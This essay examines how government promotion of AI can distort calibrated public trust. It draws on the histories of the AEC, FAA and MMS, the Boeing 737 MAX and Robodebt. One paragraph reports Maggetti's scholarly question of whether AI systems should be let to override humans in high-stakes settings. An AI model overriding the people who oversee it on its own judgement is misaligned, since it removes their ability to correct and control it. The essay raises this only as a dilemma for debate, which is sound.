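# When governments promote AI and also regulate it: the effect on public trust and safety oversight

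## What calibrated trust is, and how government promotion can disturb it

Most governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) also promote it. They pay for research, buy AI systems for their own departments and encourage firms and citizens to use the technology, while their agencies write and enforce safety rules. Up to a point the two roles support each other, since few people will rely on a technology that they think nobody checks. But they can also conflict, because a government that has promised growth from AI has a reason to play down its faults. People who notice this may discount everything officials tell them about safety, including what is true. Can a government encourage people to use AI and also give them good reason to believe it when it says AI is safe?

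According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, public bodies play a dual role: they are attracted to AI because it promises efficiency, and they must also protect citizens from the harm it may do. A body has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote an activity and to regulate its risks. A government can avoid this by giving promotion to one ministry and regulation to another, although the same cabinet may still set both budgets. It can also come close to a dual mandate without changing any agency's statute by issuing an adoption mandate, which is an order or target for public bodies or regulators to increase the use of AI.

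### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary for trust in AI comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories, which the engineers John Lee and Katrina See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the act of depending on that agent. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust a machine and lack the time to switch it on, or use a machine without trusting it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from people, but changed their own judgements about as much after either.

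Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a system or institution deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Everett and colleagues point out that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have, some of which are misleading.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with a system's capability on one axis and a person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust lies above it, and undertrust, which they call distrust, lies below it. Both terms also commonly cover the resulting behaviour, which is relying on a system more or less than its reliability warrants. The pilots of an Airbus A320 overtrusted their autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*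 overtrusted a faulty navigation system and drifted off course until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators undertrusted automated controllers, rejecting them and losing their benefits. Many cases of overtrust involve automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which matters a good deal for public policy. Resolution is how closely trust rises and falls with capability, and it is poor when people give much the same trust to systems of very different quality.

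In Lee and See's account, whether a system is worth trusting depends on its capability, the suitability of its method and the purpose it serves. Purpose matters especially when a state uses AI on people who did not ask for it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that a person may rightly distrust even a well-designed system if the social setting gives good reason to think that its owner uses it against that person's interests. For example, a claimant might have reason to be wary of a fraud detector that is right 95 times in 100 if they cannot contest its mistakes.

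Raising trust across the board is the wrong goal if trust is meant to be calibrated. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk from 2013, called more trust "a stupid aim". She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, and gave the savers who handed their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of misplaced trust. She would decide whom to trust by asking whether a person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a teacher to teach reading, for example, but not to drive the school minibus. She also thought that talk of "rebuilding trust" gets things backwards, because trust is something other people give. In her view, an institution can only be trustworthy and supply evidence that outsiders can use, preferably by making itself vulnerable to them, as a shop does when it takes back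 socks without asking questions. The equivalent for a government might be to publish a tool's error rate, or to suspend a disputed decision until somebody has checked it.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems, A and B, each make 1,000 recommendations. A is right 95% of the time and B 70%, so A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 300. People don't know about this difference and accept 60% of the recommendations from each, whether right or wrong. They accept 30 of A's mistakes and 180 of B's, for a total of 210.

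Suppose the government now runs a campaign promoting AI in general, and acceptance rises to 80% for both systems. People then accept 40 of A's mistakes and 240 of B's, 280 in total. If the government had instead published how often each system is right, and people had responded by accepting 90% of A's recommendations and 30% of B's, the number of accepted mistakes would have fallen to 135, with 45 from A and 90 from B.

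| | Acceptance of A | Acceptance of B | Average acceptance | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 210 | 990 |
| After the general campaign | 80% | 80% | 80% | 280 | 1,320 |
| After information on each system | 90% | 30% | 60% | 135 | 1,065 |

Average acceptance is 60% after the information, the same as before. Anyone who surveyed average trust would count the campaign as a success and miss the improvement from the information.

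The last column shows a benefit of the campaign, which leads people to accept 330 more right outputs, though also 70 more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. If rejecting a recommendation does neither good nor harm, the campaign leaves people better off than at the start as long as a wrong acceptance does less than about 4.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. It even does better than the information if that ratio is under about 1.8. This may well be true of software that suggests wording for a letter, but it is much less likely for software that tells an official to stop somebody's benefit. The campaign's defect is that it raises trust in A and B together, so people accept more wrong outputs whenever they accept more right ones, whereas the information leads them to accept more right outputs and fewer wrong ones.

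Real people would respond less neatly. *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) cites an experiment in which very detailed information about an AI system's inner workings sometimes confused the public. That fits O'Neill's demand for simple evidence, since a single error rate may be more useful to the public than a technical file.

### Manufactured trust, and the price of distrust

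The general campaign in the example comes close to what the political scientists Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti warn against in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*. They complain that debates on trustworthy AI are full of advice on raising citizens' trust, often with little regard to whether the systems deserve it, and they trace this to a preoccupation with user acceptance. They think that trying to maximise trust in AI decisions regardless of performance could produce "manufactured trust". The text of a 2025 ECPR conference panel on the same theme, *Worthy of Trust?*, describes this as inflated trust that does not reflect a system's underlying quality.

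They instead want some vigilance, or "healthy skepticism", which they consider crucial to fairness, transparency and accountability in how governments adopt and use AI. They presumably reason that people who expect mistakes look for them and complain, and that complaints give an agency a reason to fix its tools. Their warning is about a risk, though. Showing that a particular campaign inflated trust would require knowing how far trust rose and how good the systems were.

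Undertrust also does harm, because useful tools go unused. Busuioc and Maggetti acknowledge that unconditional distrust of AI in the public sector may undermine the legitimacy and effectiveness of government. Maggetti lists distrust of a trustworthy system as one possible mismatch between trust and trustworthiness, notes that it carries opportunity costs, and calls for transparency and assurances of accountability to correct it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) observe in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that undertrust in medicine can cause physical harm. O'Neill made a similar point about vaccines in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, saying that parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. A government with good evidence that a tool works therefore has good reason to tell people so.

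Everyone in this exchange treats trust in bad systems and distrust of good ones as mistakes, but they disagree about which is more likely and which does more harm. Maggetti describes misplaced distrust as erring on the safe side and misplaced trust as dangerous. He notes that in public services people can rarely opt out, or can do so only by accepting some disadvantage. He prefers "watchful trust", which is trust backed by vigilant oversight. That seems right for decisions about benefits or policing, but it is less persuasive for a diagnostic aid that outperforms the doctor, because refusing to use it is itself a risk.

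Haritz and colleagues argue that communication about an unsafe system produces unjustified confidence, while people who do not understand a safe system either accept it blindly or reject it outright. Promotion can therefore be useful, but only after somebody has established what the system can do, a condition that both sides should accept. One Australian department seems to have done something like this. *How to demonstrate trustworthy use of AI in public services* (2026), a case study of a government tool that won wide acceptance, lists "radical honesty", rigorous testing and human discretion in decisions among the approaches behind it. This is a single case, and acceptance does not prove reliability, but it suggests that a government need not oversell a tool to get people to accept it.

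### How promotion could do harm

Promotion could change what citizens believe, how officials treat an AI tool's output, or how strictly an agency applies its own rules. Each can happen without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, a 2024 article by Maggetti and two colleagues, makes a similar distinction between the trustworthiness of an algorithm, of the people who operate it and of the institutions that regulate it.

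According to *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), the public has neither the expertise nor the capacity to assess individual AI systems, and often cannot tell when it is dealing with one. People therefore have to rely on someone else's word, much as they trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind the profession, an example that Lee and See borrow from organisational research. This is why a regulator's assurance can persuade people whom an advertisement would not. If the assurance is wrong, the people who believed it were not necessarily careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, but it can be justified even when that party is not. Since people seldom choose whether a public body uses AI on them, the damage may show up less in what they adopt than in the wrong decisions they never appeal.

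Official enthusiasm may also backfire. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust the institutions that govern it, and others because they distrust those institutions and hope that machines will replace them. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. If both are true, a minister's endorsement could reassure one group and put off the other, whatever the quality of the system.

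Officials can overtrust a tool even if the public has never heard of it. Maggetti cites research in which decision-makers deferred to AI despite obvious errors, and gives the example of an official who assumes a welfare eligibility algorithm is infallible and follows it when a human check would have caught the mistake. Promotion might strengthen this bias if managers present a tool as proven, or if an adoption mandate leads them to track how often staff use it but not how often they rightly overrule it. Promotion might equally correct undertrust. Other studies have found that people drop algorithmic advice after seeing even minor errors and return to human judgement that is no better.

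Maggetti's idea of reciprocal trust adds a complication. He argues that designers generally build AI systems to treat the data and instructions they receive as sound. He regards this as functionally equivalent to trusting people, though he does not credit the systems with feelings or consciousness. If an agency's records are poor, the output will be poor too, so an official who defers to the output is in effect trusting the records. Maggetti also asks whether regulators should let some systems question or override humans in high-stakes settings. His thought experiments, modeled on the Soviet nuclear false alarm of 1983 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, leave him with the dilemma that a system with enough autonomy to stop a human from causing a catastrophe also has enough to cause one.

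Promotion can weaken enforcement even when no one holds a false belief about AI. Staff at an agency with a dual mandate may know precisely how unreliable a product is and still postpone a rule, or accept thin evidence from a developer, because strictness would slow the growth that they must also deliver. Outsiders will find this hard to detect because, as O'Neill remarked in her 2009 lecture, the untrustworthy have to hide the fact. She also held that accountability has to both give institutions an incentive to perform and inform the public, and that no one can split these tasks into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". An agency that must both regulate and promote AI will be tempted to split them that way. However, close contact with developers might teach its staff about faults that a more distant regulator would miss.

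Actual cases test these routes. The record of agencies that both promoted and policed atomic energy, aviation or offshore drilling is mainly evidence about enforcement. Welfare failures such as Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, bear on how officials used a machine's output, and programmes to build public trust show whether campaigns change what citizens believe. Promotion may have played little part in some of these cases, because a system can also fail when its data are bad or it has no legal basis, and separating the promoter from the regulator would not have fixed either fault.

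## Atomic energy, aviation and offshore drilling: agencies told to promote what they policed

Three American agencies once had to both promote and police an industry: the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for nuclear power, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for air travel, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS) for offshore oil and gas. Politicians later separated the two jobs, wholly or partly, in all three cases, usually on the grounds that promotion had weakened safety or that the public thought it had.

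### Atomic energy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened nuclear technology to private companies and called for a programme to encourage "widespread participation" in its peaceful uses. On paper, the programme could go only as far as national defence and "the health and safety of the public" allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting the industry and writing and enforcing its safety rules, and it continued to make nuclear weapons.

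In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, historians at the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, attribute the hurry to develop nuclear power to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power, and one commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". Electricity companies hesitated because reactors would cost more than fossil fuel plants and nobody could rule out a serious accident. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC, wanted faster results. In 1956 two of its members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which Congress narrowly rejected. Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started.

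The conflict came into the open in 1956, over a permit for a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied in January to build it within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew this type much less well than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit, three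 to one. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before satisfying themselves about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Walker and Wellock think the commissioners saw growth as a more immediate need than safety, but not a more important one. Safety questions were matters of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that science would answer them than that anyone would build reactors. The panel's doubts turned out to be reasonable. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the Lake Erie reactor and part of its fuel melted, although nobody was harmed.

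The Joint Committee was furious, and its staff considered whether Congress should split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit qualified people. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, instead proposed to give the expert panel a basis in law, publish its reports on licence applications and require public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these measures, but Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provided $500 million of government accident insurance for reactor owners. The AEC kept its dual mandate but could no longer overrule its experts in private.

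This did not save the AEC's reputation. Early opinion polls had shown strong support for nuclear power, but by the summer of 1971 distrust of the agency was growing. It had declined to regulate the warm water that plants discharged into rivers, saying it lacked the legal power, and the courts agreed. It then opposed bills to give it that power unless they also covered fossil fuel plants. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that the agency's radiation limits would allow 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most specialists thought this far too high, and most plants released less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases. The AEC still proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold in 1971, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

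By this stage people discounted what the AEC told them even when the evidence supported it, which is undertrust. Walker and Wellock quote a student who had heard a radiation expert from a government laboratory debate one of the agency's critics: "we can't believe him. He works for the government." They add that the quarrels obscured much of the strict regulation that AEC staff had imposed against the industry's wishes. The dual mandate gave critics an easy argument, and one compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. But the Vietnam War had also damaged faith in government generally, and the AEC made other mistakes, such as announcing a nuclear waste store in a Kansas salt mine before properly studying the geology. The history does not show how much each of these contributed to the distrust.

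Critics of the AEC and President Richard Nixon both eventually favored splitting it. The critics wanted a regulator without a promotional job, while Nixon, after the 1973 oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress abolished the AEC, gave its licensing and regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave the rest to a research and development agency. Congress also said that each side should have adequate technical resources, which at least formally addressed the staffing worry of the 1950s. Both agencies opened in January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

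On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. When a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff called it "generic" and licensed each plant without solving it. They did this with a question that the expert panel had raised in 1976 about the reactor that later failed. Under the two-step licensing system of 1954, which the NRC inherited, the full safety review took place only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, so reviewers could be reluctant to order major changes.

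Some of these faults look like habits left over from the duty to promote nuclear power, but others had little to do with promotion. The NRC required companies to analyse accidents in which one component failed, but at Three Mile Island several did. It had no office to study how operators and machines worked together. Staff had warned that a water-level reading could mislead operators, but the warning got lost between offices. The split gave the NRC a clear purpose, but four years later it still lacked the organisation and attitudes that purpose required.

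More recently, critics have complained instead that the NRC is too cautious. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told it to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, argued in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025) that this did not make the agency a promoter of nuclear energy. He reasoned that Congress had asked the NRC to refrain from imposing unnecessary limits, which implied that some limits are necessary. He also noted that Congress had dropped an early draft that would have amended the 1974 Act itself. Days later the NRC (2025) adopted a mission statement, using wording two of his colleagues had proposed, under which it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

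President Donald Trump read the same law differently. In an executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, he declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The order sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and cuts the expert panel that Anderson had strengthened to the minimum the law allows. Trump argued that excessive caution also does harm. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. The NRC can't be the only cause, since rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also deterred utilities. But the order does identify a real weakness of separation, because a body responsible only for safety gets no credit for the benefits of what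 it approves.

The NRC has since begun to rewrite its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports a 553-page proposal from this summer. In October, according to Newsroom America (2026), the NRC issued a final rule that lets commercial licence applicants use analyses and test data from demonstration programmes at the energy and defence departments. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the regulator may now rely on safety evidence from the side of government that Congress separated from it in 1974. This may be sensible, because the department's data could be very good, but it means the organisation chart doesn't show how separate the two roles are.

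### Aviation

Congress wrote the FAA's dual mandate into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. According to FLYING Magazine's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, the agency was to regulate air commerce so as to promote its development and safety, and to promote, encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The Atomic Energy Act had made safety a limit on promotion, whereas the 1958 act listed development and safety together.

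On 11 May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent old oxygen generators, which can start fires, as ordinary cargo. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and is independent of the FAA, blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. The FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that kind, although the board had asked for them after a cargo fire in 1988. Soon after the crash the transport secretary, Federico Peña, assured the public that ValuJet was safe, before his department's FAA inspectors had finished examining the airline. Five weeks later ValuJet stopped flying, after the inspectors had found serious deficiencies.

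Congress responded within five months with the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed most of the language about promotion. The FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who agreed the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to alter the FAA's organisation or functions.

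American airlines became much safer afterwards, with no crash that killed large numbers of people between February 2009 and January 2025. The new wording is unlikely to be the reason, since Congress had not meant it to change what the FAA did. The FAA gives much of the credit to a joint programme, begun in the late 1990s, in which it works with airlines and manufacturers to study accident data and agree on remedies. If that is right, a close working relationship with industry saved lives, and a stricter separation might have made that relationship harder to build.

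### Offshore drilling

The Interior Department created the MMS in 1982. The offshore leasing law required the department to make the seabed available for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards", and the department handed most of that work to the new agency. The MMS leased tracts to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the proceeds. Collecting that money gave the agency a stake in production that the AEC and the FAA had never had.

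On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began a spill that, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that six years before the spill, a consultant had warned that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, and the Minerals Management Service had required no changes. The agency had also suppressed its own scientists' warnings about Arctic drilling, and employees had accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from the companies they dealt with.

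Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced a plan to divide the MMS because its missions conflicted. One successor now sells leases, another enforces safety rules and a third collects the money. Unlike the 1996 aviation law, this was a real reorganisation, but its results have been mixed. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight, including outdated investigation procedures. Separation also did not shield the bureau from an administration's energy policy. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, it loosened the well-control rules it had adopted in response to the spill.

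Japan's nuclear regulator also belonged to a body that promoted the industry. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy and industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. It found that the regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the site. The commission also warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would solve nothing if the underlying attitudes stayed the same. In 2012 Japan moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the industry ministry. The new authority imposed much tougher standards, and in 2024 it refused for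 the first time to let a reactor restart. In Japan the change in structure does seem to have changed the regulator's behaviour, though a disaster on that scale would have made almost any regulator stricter.

### Was the dual mandate the cause?

These cases are a biased sample because each reform followed a failure. An agency that promotes and regulates an industry without mishap doesn't prompt an inquiry, and when a disaster happens under an agency that only regulates, people seldom blame the agency's structure. A fairer test would compare many agencies that do both jobs with many that only regulate.

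Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, has done the most to make that comparison. In his doctoral dissertation, he found that regulators that also had other purposes performed worse than those that only regulated. His 2018 article *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* covers a broad set of US federal agencies and similarly finds that the more programmes an agency ran, the worse it performed. He attributes this largely to conflicts in which one programme requires an agency to help the same people or firms that another requires it to restrain. This suggests that a regulator's main work would suffer more from promoting the firms it inspects than from unrelated tasks such as publishing statistics.

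These findings partly support the usual lesson. But they are averages over very different agencies, and Congress may tend to give several purposes to agencies whose work is already difficult. Such an agency could perform badly because its work is hard, not because it has several purposes. The comparison also does not show whether two separate agencies would have done better with the same tasks.

Carrigan doubts that they always would. *Structured to Fail?* (2017) examines three regulators whose mixed missions commentators had blamed for disasters: the MMS, the Federal Reserve, which supervised banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Japanese agency. The book challenges that explanation using statistics, a formal model and a case study of offshore drilling.

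The structure of the MMS partly supports his doubts. Its revenue and offshore programmes were already separate divisions under separate managers, and the revenue staff worked mainly from an office in Colorado, far from the rigs. The worst of the scandal over sex and drugs concerned revenue staff there, although some inspectors on the Gulf coast had also accepted gifts. Salazar's reform therefore legally separated programmes that already operated largely apart. President Barack Obama's national commission on the spill did think that the pursuit of revenue had crowded out safety. But it also found that the agency's regulators lacked the money and technical training to keep up with deepwater drilling, and a reorganisation does not provide either.

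Politics may have mattered more than either. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political commentary on the spill, argues that when the MMS rushed permits like the Deepwater Horizon's, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. Congress could have used the same means, such as budgets, hearings and appointments, to get speed from a stand-alone safety bureau. The AEC's history fits this only in part. The Joint Committee pressed for reactors harder than the AEC did, but it also protested when the AEC approved one too readily.

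### Why the measurable goal wins

The legal scholar Eric Biber's article *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), on agencies with many goals, offers an explanation for most of these cases that doesn't assume anyone was corrupt or careless. As Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) summarises it, agencies will do worse on a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure, because they get little reward for success that nobody can see. New reactors, leases and royalties are easy to count, but a regulator gets no visible credit for preventing an accident.

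Suppose an agency has 100 staff-days to divide between licensing and safety checks. Both have diminishing returns, and the public benefit from each is the square root of the days spent on it. The best division is 50 days each, for a total benefit of about 14.1. Now suppose Congress sees all of the benefit from licensing but only half of the benefit from safety checks. If the agency wants credit from Congress, it will maximise √L + ½√S, where L and S are the days spent on licensing and safety. It will spend 80 days on licensing and 20 on safety, and the public benefit will fall to about 13.4. In general, the ratio of S to L is the square of the share of safety benefits that Congress can see. If Congress sees only a quarter, safety gets one day for every 16 spent on licensing.

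Splitting the agency into two bodies with 50 days each would restore the balance, as long as the safety staff stayed nearly as effective. They might become less effective because they would no longer learn from colleagues who deal with the industry every day. If they lost more than about a fifth of their effectiveness, the public would be safer than before the split but worse off overall. The gain would also vanish if Congress set each body's budget by its visible results, because it would then fund 80 days of licensing and 20 of safety. Something like this may explain why the separate drilling safety bureau had trouble building up its expertise.

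Making safety work more visible addresses the cause directly. If Congress could see the full benefit of the checks, the combined agency would choose 50 days each without reorganisation. Anderson's 1957 reform worked partly this way, because publishing the expert panel's reports let Congress and the public see which safety questions the AEC had left open.

### Combining and separating

Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to make the general case for combining the roles. An agency with several missions performs worse because it is unsure which of them the politicians who oversee it value most. But the tasks behind competing missions often need coordination, and coordination becomes more important as the uncertainty becomes more harmful. Splitting an agency may therefore do the most harm where the argument for a split looks strongest. For example, a leasing office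 that never talks to the safety engineers may sell tracts that nobody yet knows how to drill safely. Carrigan also warns that one of the goals may be neglected after a split.

Carrigan's main example of shared knowledge is the Federal Reserve. He reports that defenders of its combined role said supervising banks gave it data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend to banks in trouble, while opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision. The Joint Committee's staff also had shared knowledge in mind in the 1950s, when most people who understood reactors worked on building them. This argument is strongest while a technology is new and experts are few, and weakens as the field grows. James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman in 1971, made much the same point when he told industry leaders that protecting their business had been justified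 while it was young, but that his agency's job was now to referee.

A combined agency can also weigh benefits against risks. An agency that must answer for both lost growth and accidents has a reason not to ban a useful product over a trivial danger. This reasoning is behind Trump's order on the NRC and, in milder forms, the United Kingdom's Growth Duty and Singapore's choice of a single agency to develop and regulate its digital sector. Hanson thought the NRC should not do this weighing. Its legal task was to decide whether a particular use of nuclear technology was safe enough, and what people see as a benefit to society can change within a few years. He wanted the agency's experts to stick to the technical questions, which leaves elected politicians to decide how much nuclear power the country should have.

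His position illustrates what seems to be the best argument for separation, that it makes the conflict visible to others. When two agencies disagree about a reactor, ministers or legislators have to settle the matter and someone has to defend the result, whereas the head of a single agency can settle an internal disagreement quietly, as the AEC tried to do in 1956. Separation also makes a regulator's assurances more believable, because the regulator gains nothing from the industry's success. The AEC's experience in the early 1970s suggests that this credibility matters a lot even when the regulator's science is sound. But the benefit depends on the regulator being able to check the industry's claims for itself.

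### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's experience after 1996 shows what can happen when it can't. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS could act on a single sensor, and in both crashes that sensor's readings were wrong. Boeing had not mentioned the software in the pilots' manuals.

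Congress had taken most of the promotional language out of the FAA's mandate 22 years before the first crash. But the FAA still depended on Boeing for much of its knowledge, because it let Boeing employees do a large part of the certification work on its behalf. Congress had encouraged this practice, which spares the government from hiring thousands of engineers and uses the people who know the aircraft best. In 2020 the House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

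After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, it said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it a day later, after China, the European Union and many others had already acted. The agency therefore knew a good deal about the risk and tolerated it, much as the AEC had in 1956, although the FAA had no strong statutory duty to promote the industry it regulated.

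Removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation was clearly not enough, though it may still have been worth doing. Boeing was the country's only maker of large airliners, the FAA could not easily replace the company's engineers, and a grounding would have cost billions of dollars. Those pressures would have existed under any mandate. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to address the FAA's dependence on Boeing. It gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who act for it, banned the company from interfering with them and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and capped production of the aircraft.

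## Robodebt: Australia's unlawful automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, two Australian government departments designed an automated debt scheme, used it on people who had claimed welfare benefits, and answered the complaints about it themselves, whereas the American agencies in the last section judged what private companies had built. Through the scheme, known as Robodebt, the government demanded about A$1.75 billion, all of which it later cancelled or repaid because the calculation behind the debts was unlawful.

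Two official inquiries have examined the evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, covered the whole affair. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission considered only whether six people Holmes had referred to it had acted corruptly. The inquiries agree on how the scheme worked but disagree about how much some of the people in charge knew.

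### How the scheme worked

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. How much a person could receive depended on what they earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks. Employers reported wages to the Australian Taxation Office, usually as one figure for the financial year.

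Human Services used a computer to compare the employers' figures with what each person had reported. When the two did not match, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights it covered, which meant 26 for a full year. Wherever this average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department inferred that they had hidden the difference and worked out how much less benefit it should have paid. It then demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty.

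Human Services could recover a debt without going to court. It withheld part of current recipients' benefits if they did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days. It could take former recipients' tax refunds or savings, hand their cases to debt collectors, or stop them from leaving the country.

Compliance officers had used averaging before Robodebt, as BTW Media notes, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched what they had earned. An officer would read the file, talk to the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to get records from the employer. Under Robodebt the recipient had to find the evidence, sometimes for work done five years earlier, when nobody had warned them to keep their payslips. If they failed, the department treated the average as proof.

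This allowed Human Services to pursue far more mismatches. It had already reviewed about 20,000 for each of the first three financial years the scheme covered. It now planned to follow up 866,857, which would have taken about 43 years at 20,000 a year.

### A false debt, worked through

Suppose a single person without children earns A$26,000 between July and December 2011, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job. From January to June 2012 they claim Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time, for 13 fortnights and correctly report no income. The full payment was roughly A$490 a fortnight, so they receive about A$6,370.

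Under the income test at the time, a recipient could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. They then lost 50 cents for each dollar between A$62 and A$250, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. If the employer's record covers the whole financial year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person had no income. An income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by A$94 for the part up to A$250 and A$450 for the rest, a total of A$544, which is more than the full payment. The department would therefore conclude that the person should have received nothing in those 13 fortnights, and would demand A$6,370 that the person did not owe, or about A$7,000 with the penalty.

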